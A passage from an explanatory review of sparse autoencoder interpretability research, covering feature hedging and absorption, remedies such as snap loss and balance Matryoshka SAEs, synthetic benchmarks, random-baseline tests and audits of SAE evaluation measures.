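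They then made f₂ appear in 20% of samples with f₁ and in 10% of those without it. The latent included some of f₂ with an L1 coefficient of 0.001, but none with a coefficient of 0.1. Here, a latent that contains f₂ also fires when f₂ appears without f₁. If the correlation is weak enough, a stronger L1 penalty can therefore outweigh the benefit of including f₂.

When they reversed the two rates, so that f₂ was less common when f₁ was present, the latent included a negative amount of f₂. The offset helps explain why the amount is negative. It can match how often f₂ appears when f₁ is absent, but it is then too high when f₁ is present, and the latent's negative component corrects for this. A stronger penalty didn't help here, because a negative component doesn't make the latent fire more often. It didn't help in the parent-child case either, because the child never appears alone, so including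 it gives the latent no other inputs to fire on.

With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both features exactly in the positively and negatively correlated cases, even at the lower penalty. So in these experiments, the features mixed only when the SAE had a single latent. But *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that correlated features also mix when the L0 is set too low.

The harm from hedging depends on how the latent is used. In the parent-child example, the latent fires at 0.97 when the parent is alone and at 1.20 when the child is also present. It never misses the parent, so in this respect it is a better detector than an absorbed latent. But adding its direction to a model's activations to strengthen the parent would also add some of the child. When features are merely correlated, a mixed latent can also fire when its main feature is absent.

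### Looking for hedging in language models

Hedging can't be measured directly in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues looked at what happens when an SAE gets more latents. If an old latent contains part of a feature that had no latent of its own, it should lose that part when a new latent takes over the feature.

They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens of text, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. For each original latent, they took the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions and measured how much of this difference lay in the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions. They then subtracted the result for 64 random directions and averaged over the original latents to get the hedging degree. They used the decoder because absorption should leave the parent latent's decoder direction unchanged.

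The experiments covered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. At widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, the hedging degree never fell to zero. It was much higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. The layer and the L0 made little difference, although very sparse SAEs of one type seemed to hedge somewhat more.

The hedging degree drops with width, as expected from hedging, and comparing two versions trained on the same text rules out further training as the cause of the change. But the hedging degree also depends on the number of latents added, rising until that number reaches about 250, so it doesn't measure what fraction of a latent is wrong. The new latents may also be mixtures themselves, so a shift along their directions doesn't prove that the old latents have moved closer to true features.

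In one example, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The new latent fired on references, within HTML code, to CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. Latent 3094 lost more of the new latent's direction than any other old latent. It fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that often introduces a link to a CSS file. Because "rel" can also introduce other things, "rel" and CSS resemble a parent and a child concept. This is a single case, but the measurement was enough to identify the related latent without any information about its meaning.

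### Snap loss

Since squared error causes hedging, one possible remedy is to change the error term. If training minimizes the length of the error instead of its square, the average for one parent and one child becomes

p_alone sin θ + p_both (cos θ − sin θ)

for angles between 0° and 45°. This expression is lowest at one end of the range, either at the clean parent (0°) or at an equal mixture (45°). The clean parent has the lower value when p_both is less than about 0.71 times p_alone.

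Chanin and colleagues used this difference to design a training method called snap loss. It begins with squared error, which has a single minimum that is often close to the parent, and switches to the unsquared length partway through training. The latent should then "snap" to the parent.

Snap loss recovered the correct feature in the single-latent tests with parent-child, positively correlated and negatively correlated features, but it was less reliable in larger tests. In a test with 20 features and five latents, it greatly reduced the mixing when the features without latents each appeared about 10% of the time, but not when they each appeared 15% of the time. It also failed for a parent feature that had 14 children and never appeared without at least one of them.

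Snap loss made no visible difference on language models. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, a public release of SAEs for three Gemma models, includes versions for Gemma-2-2B trained with and without snap loss. At layer 12, both explain 72.6% of the variance, and the release notes report little practical difference between them. Hedging in these SAEs is either too small to notice or too large for snap loss to remove. We can't use the hedging degree to tell which, because it doesn't measure how far a latent is from the true feature.

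### Balancing the two errors

The other remedy uses absorption to cancel hedging. In a Matryoshka SAE, hedging in the inner level adds a positive component of the child to the parent's encoder, while absorption, which the outer levels encourage, adds a negative one. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each level's loss its own weight, β, and called the result a balance Matryoshka SAE. It is an ordinary Matryoshka SAE when every weight is one, and an ordinary SAE when every weight except the outermost level's is zero.

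They tested this on a parent that appeared in 25% of samples and three children that each accompanied it 15% of the time. The inner level had one latent and the full SAE had four. The parent's encoder showed absorption when β was zero and hedging when the inner level ignored the outer loss entirely. At β = 0.25 the two effects nearly canceled and the SAE was almost perfect. But training started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that a balanced SAE stays close to the true features, not that it would find them from a random start.

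A single weight cannot suit every child. When the three children accompanied the parent 2%, 20% and 50% of the time, the best weight was about 0.17, but the parent's latent still had slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one. Chanin and colleagues suggested learning a separate weight for each latent, but left this to future work.

On Gemma-2-2B they used five levels, from 128 latents to 32,768. The outermost level had a weight of one, and each level further in had the weight of the next one out times a fixed multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.75, the innermost level had a weight of 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32. They trained ten SAEs for each multiplier and compared them on several tests:

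- Sparse probing trains a classifier on only the few latents that best predict a concept.
- The feature-splitting test measures how far a first-letter concept is spread over several latents.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents for one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) switches off the latents for a misleading cue, such as gender, and checks whether a classifier for something else, such as profession, becomes less biased.

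A multiplier of around 0.75 gave better results than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and TPP, and absorption stayed low. SCR results were better at higher multipliers, which puzzled Chanin and colleagues because SCR and TPP are supposed to measure much the same thing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later concluded that neither should be used to evaluate SAEs. Without them, the evidence for 0.75 comes mainly from sparse probing and feature splitting. Bussmann and colleagues had also cited TPP and SCR in favor of standard Matryoshka SAEs, although their absorption result doesn't depend on either.

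Standard Matryoshka SAEs may already get some of this balancing. Training can either let the outer levels' losses adjust the inner latents or prevent them from doing so. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* lets them because, although the outer losses encourage absorption, a little absorption can offset hedging.

Researchers have continued to use the Matryoshka design despite feature hedging. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, from December 2025, describes a much larger collection of SAEs trained with a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption.

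## Later tests and other negative results about sparse autoencoders

### Too few active latents

Chanin and colleagues found feature hedging in SAEs with fewer latents than features. *Sparse but Wrong* reports the same kind of mixing in SAEs that have a latent for every feature but let too few latents fire at once.

Most of its experiments use BatchTopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the strongest activations in each batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter can set the L0 directly, including to non-integer values.

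The first test had five features, each present in 40% of samples, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features exactly. At 1.8, it moved away from the correct solution even though training had started there. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0, but none of each other's features. When the correlations were negative, the components were negative too.

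At an L0 of 1.8, some of the features present have no active latent. The active latents can reduce the resulting error by including part of a feature that often occurs with their own. Negative correlations may do more damage in language, because most pairs of topics rarely appear together. *Sparse but Wrong* gives the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

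A larger test used 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained at that L0 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. At 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for common features were the worst.

The experimenters then built an SAE from the true features and also limited it to an L0 of 5. Its MSE was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong latents. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity. If the L0 was too low, a method that found the true features would look worse on this plot than one that mixed them.

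Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so *Sparse but Wrong* estimates it indirectly. If latents are clean, most decoder directions should barely overlap with a given input, whereas mixed latents overlap with many inputs. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this overlap rose sharply once the L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks peaked near the same L0, but many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

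These results are good evidence that a very low L0 is harmful, but they don't show that 200 is the correct value. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma-2-2B seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so there may be no single value that suits every latent. Still, unlike changing the width, raising a low L0 should reduce both absorption and this kind of mixing. Chanin and colleagues, and later Dvořák, measured less absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs with a higher L0.

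### Thousands of synthetic features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) scaled up the toy model to 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which each parent has four children. A child can appear only with its parent and never with a sibling. Features also have weaker correlations with one another, and 34 are present on average. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because an SAE for a language model presumably also has fewer latents than the model has features.

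No SAE recovered the features cleanly. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting the feature closest to each latent. Linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes had the advantage of training on the correct labels, but their score shows that the activations contained the information needed to detect these features.

Better reconstruction again did not reliably mean better feature recovery. Matryoshka SAEs explained relatively little of the variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstructions but recovered the features poorly. Strengthening the correlations between features raised the explained variance and lowered F1, as expected from hedging. The drop in F1 was small, so these correlations probably explain only part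 of the gap between the SAEs and the probes.

SAEs can also fail without any co-occurrence. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20, so it had enough latents and enough active ones. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's decoder direction was above 0.8.

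When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE found three of the 3,200. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as researchers expect in language models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

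Interference may explain much of the low recovery rates. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude, so the 20 features present give an absent feature an apparent strength of roughly ±0.5. By this estimate, around 50 absent features would look as strong as one that is present. The same estimate for *SynthSAEBench* gives about ±0.2, so almost no absent features would look that strong there. The TopK result shows that an SAE could still learn the directions in the easier setting, but the low recovery rates are weak evidence about the mixing in *Broken Latents*.

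The two groups also disagree about which design is best. Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on the *SynthSAEBench* data, and Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features worst. Their training settings and matching score differed from those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not include TopK SAEs in their comparison.

### Random baselines and unreliable benchmarks

When the true features are unknown, researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues tested these measures on language models by training SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. They fixed the decoder directions in one baseline and the encoder directions in another. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

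These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160:

| | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing test changes latents to alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and checks whether related facts stay the same. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88 on a separate test of how well a language model could describe what makes a latent fire.

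Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is a little strong. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30. The baselines are also less random than they sound. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach about 0.6 with a true feature. In the SAEs with a frozen decoder, training could still adjust the encoder, which determines when a latent fires and therefore how well it works as a probe.

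Even so, the gaps are small enough that a good score doesn't prove an SAE has found a model's features. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on SAEs.

Chanin's audit of SAEBench asked whether its measures can at least rank SAEs correctly. It repeated each test with different random seeds, followed the scores during training, and compared three of the measures with the known quality of SAEs trained on synthetic data. Two measures failed badly:

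- Targeted probe perturbation had essentially no correlation with how well the SAEs matched the true features at its standard setting (−0.03). When the test switched off 500 latents, scores fell as training went on.
- Spurious correlation removal, at its standard setting, ranked an SAE built from the true features below 11 of 35 trained ones. When the test switched off 500 latents, its correlation with true quality was −0.64.

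Sparse probing did better, with correlations of up to 0.87, though even its most reliable version, which uses 113 datasets, didn't reliably distinguish similar SAEs. *Sparse but Wrong* used sparse probing to find its peak near an L0 of 200, so that result comes from one of the better measures. However, sparse probing can rank trained SAEs sensibly and still give a fairly high score to an SAE with random parts. The audit didn't cover the absorption measure because it diagnoses one particular fault rather than overall quality.

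### Comparisons with simpler methods

Other negative results concern how useful SAEs are, whatever their latents represent. Chanin summarizes three of them, all from 2025:

- Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers built on SAE latents with ordinary logistic regression on a model's activations. The SAE versions did worse when data was scarce, when labels contained errors and when the test data differed from the training data.
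- *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues) tested steering, which means changing a model's behavior toward a chosen concept. SAEs did worse than simply prompting the model. They also did worse than adding the difference between its average activations with and without the concept.
- Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar problems on a safety-related classification task in March, and announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

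Google DeepMind kept working on SAEs and released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could prove useful within 18 months.

Hedging and absorption are plausible causes of these results, because a latent with gaps is a poor classifier and one that contains a second concept is a poor steering direction. *Sparse but Wrong* notes that neither Kantamneni and colleagues nor *AxBench* explains the weak performance theoretically, and proposes a low L0 as a contributing factor. But nobody has shown that mixed latents cause most of the weak performance. To show this, researchers would have to repair the latents in a language model and see whether SAEs then matched the competing methods. SAEs might still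 perform worse with clean latents, because they discard some of the information in an activation and their training doesn't use the labels that the competing methods get.

One reply is that these comparisons test SAEs on concepts that researchers had already chosen. Logistic regression needs labeled examples of a concept, whereas an SAE's latents can suggest concepts that nobody thought to label, which researchers can then investigate by other means. A latent can be useful for this even if it misses some cases, but one that mixes two features may suggest a concept that the model doesn't use. A convincing description doesn't rule this out, given how well the soft-frozen SAE scored for descriptions.

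### Whether there is one correct set of features

Calling a latent "broken" assumes there is a correct feature for it to represent. In a toy model the experimenter chooses the features, but a language model may not have a single correct set of features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further. They first moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar latents in the smaller SAE, but others added new information that improved its performance, which showed that the smaller SAE was incomplete. They then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This split many latents into simpler parts. For example, an "Einstein" latent split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

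Training the same SAE again with a different random seed can also give a different set of features. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that such runs share only about 30% of their features.

These results show that SAEs don't find a unique set of features, but the model may still have one. Till's 2024 argument about merged latents predicts an "Einstein" latent if "scientist" and "Germany" are true features that often appear together. We would also expect one if the model has a separate Einstein feature that points in a similar direction to the others. The toy experiments can't settle this because they assume that true features exist, but they do show that an SAE can fail to find true features even when they exist.

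Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs may still be useful. They suggest that researchers either look for other ways to find basic units or choose an SAE size to suit the task.

### Theory and remedies from 2026

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) explains absorption without assuming particular frequencies or strengths. Dorrell drops the encoder and asks which decoder directions and activations would minimize squared error plus an L1 penalty.

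For two latents, the best solution must satisfy a condition on the angle θ between their decoder directions. Subtracting the average from the second latent's activation, then dividing by the absolute value of the lowest result, gives a rescaled activation that is −1 when the latent is silent and higher when it fires. −cos θ must lie within the range of these rescaled activations on inputs where the first latent is silent.

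Independent features easily satisfy this condition if each is present less than half the time. When one is absent, the other still takes values from −1 up to at least 1, so any angle θ between their directions is allowed. A child feature, however, is always absent when its parent is. Its only value is then −1, so cos θ must be 1 and the two directions must be identical. An ideal solution therefore cannot contain separate clean latents for both. Absorption avoids this problem because the parent's latent no longer fires together with the child's.

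Dorrell derives a related condition for features that have no latent. If the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the "dog" latent must include part of the "labrador" direction, even if the two features' directions are at right angles. This is essentially hedging in a parent-child pair, although Dorrell doesn't use the term. The tied SAEs in *Broken Latents* could keep parent and child separate because their encoders could not produce the activations that absorption requires.

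In an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, Dorrell found no violations of the conditions among about 14 million pairs of latents on text like the SAE's training data, but did find violations on French, German and computer code. This fits the theory, but it cannot show that absorption removed parent-child pairs from the original SAE, because the model's true features are unknown. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a latent can satisfy them and still be incorrect.

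A second theory uses "absorption" for something else. In Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, it means that a single parent latent replaces the latents for its children. Suppose k children are present, each made up of the parent direction plus a part of its own with strength α, and each active latent costs λ. Separate child latents reconstruct the input exactly at a cost of λk. One parent latent costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

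λ > α²k / (k − 1)

In the "starts with S" example, the child's latent still fires and the parent's doesn't, so this threshold doesn't predict when that kind of absorption occurs. Zhang and colleagues also describe hedging as a mismatch between encoder and decoder, and rule it out in their SAEs because the encoder and decoder directions had a median cosine similarity of 0.94. But Chanin and colleagues found that hedging affects both directions in roughly the same way, so this similarity doesn't rule out hedging as they define it.

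*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a training method that targets absorption in the original sense by adding a penalty for pairs of latents with similar decoder directions. The penalty uses the square root of the sum of each latent's squared activations over a batch.

The October 2024 toy model, in which absorption lowered the L1 penalty by a tenth, shows why this helps. In 100 samples, the parent appears 25 times, five of them with the child. Under the new measure, the clean latents score √25 + √5 ≈ 7.2 and the absorbed ones √20 + √10 ≈ 7.6, so the clean latents now have the lower penalty. The penalty also has a weight that is zero for latents at right angles. This favors the clean solution further, but it also means the penalty would not affect the orthogonal mixtures in *Broken Latents*.

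Jin and colleagues prove that their penalty discourages absorption under a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked. Matryoshka SAEs still had less absorption than SAEs trained with the penalty, but reconstructed activations less well. They also cite better results on targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, but these are weak evidence given the audit.

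Another approach changes the data. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." to break up words that usually occur together. They trained Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents and measured absorption with SAEBench, using a version of the score in which higher is better:

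| Model | L0 | Ordinary text | Masked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 20 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 160 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Masking helped most in very sparse SAEs, where absorption was worst, and slightly hurt the less sparse ones on Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 20, it also improved classification on data unlike the training data by 1.5 points for Pythia-160M and 2.4 for Gemma-2-2B, but classifiers trained directly on the models' activations were still better. Narayanaswamy and colleagues describe the absorption score as measuring whether one latent consistently fires alongside another, which is nearly the opposite of a parent latent failing to fire, but they calculated it with the standard benchmark.

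*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the parent-child relation into the SAE. A child's latent can fire only if its assigned parent's latent does, so it can no longer fire in place of the parent's. The difficulty is choosing the right parent. In one case, a latent for time expressions always fired when a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" did, even though the concepts are unrelated. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents to help reconstruct the child's concept. Their training loss sums the squared errors at successive levels, as in a Matryoshka SAE, so the pressure toward hedging probably remains.
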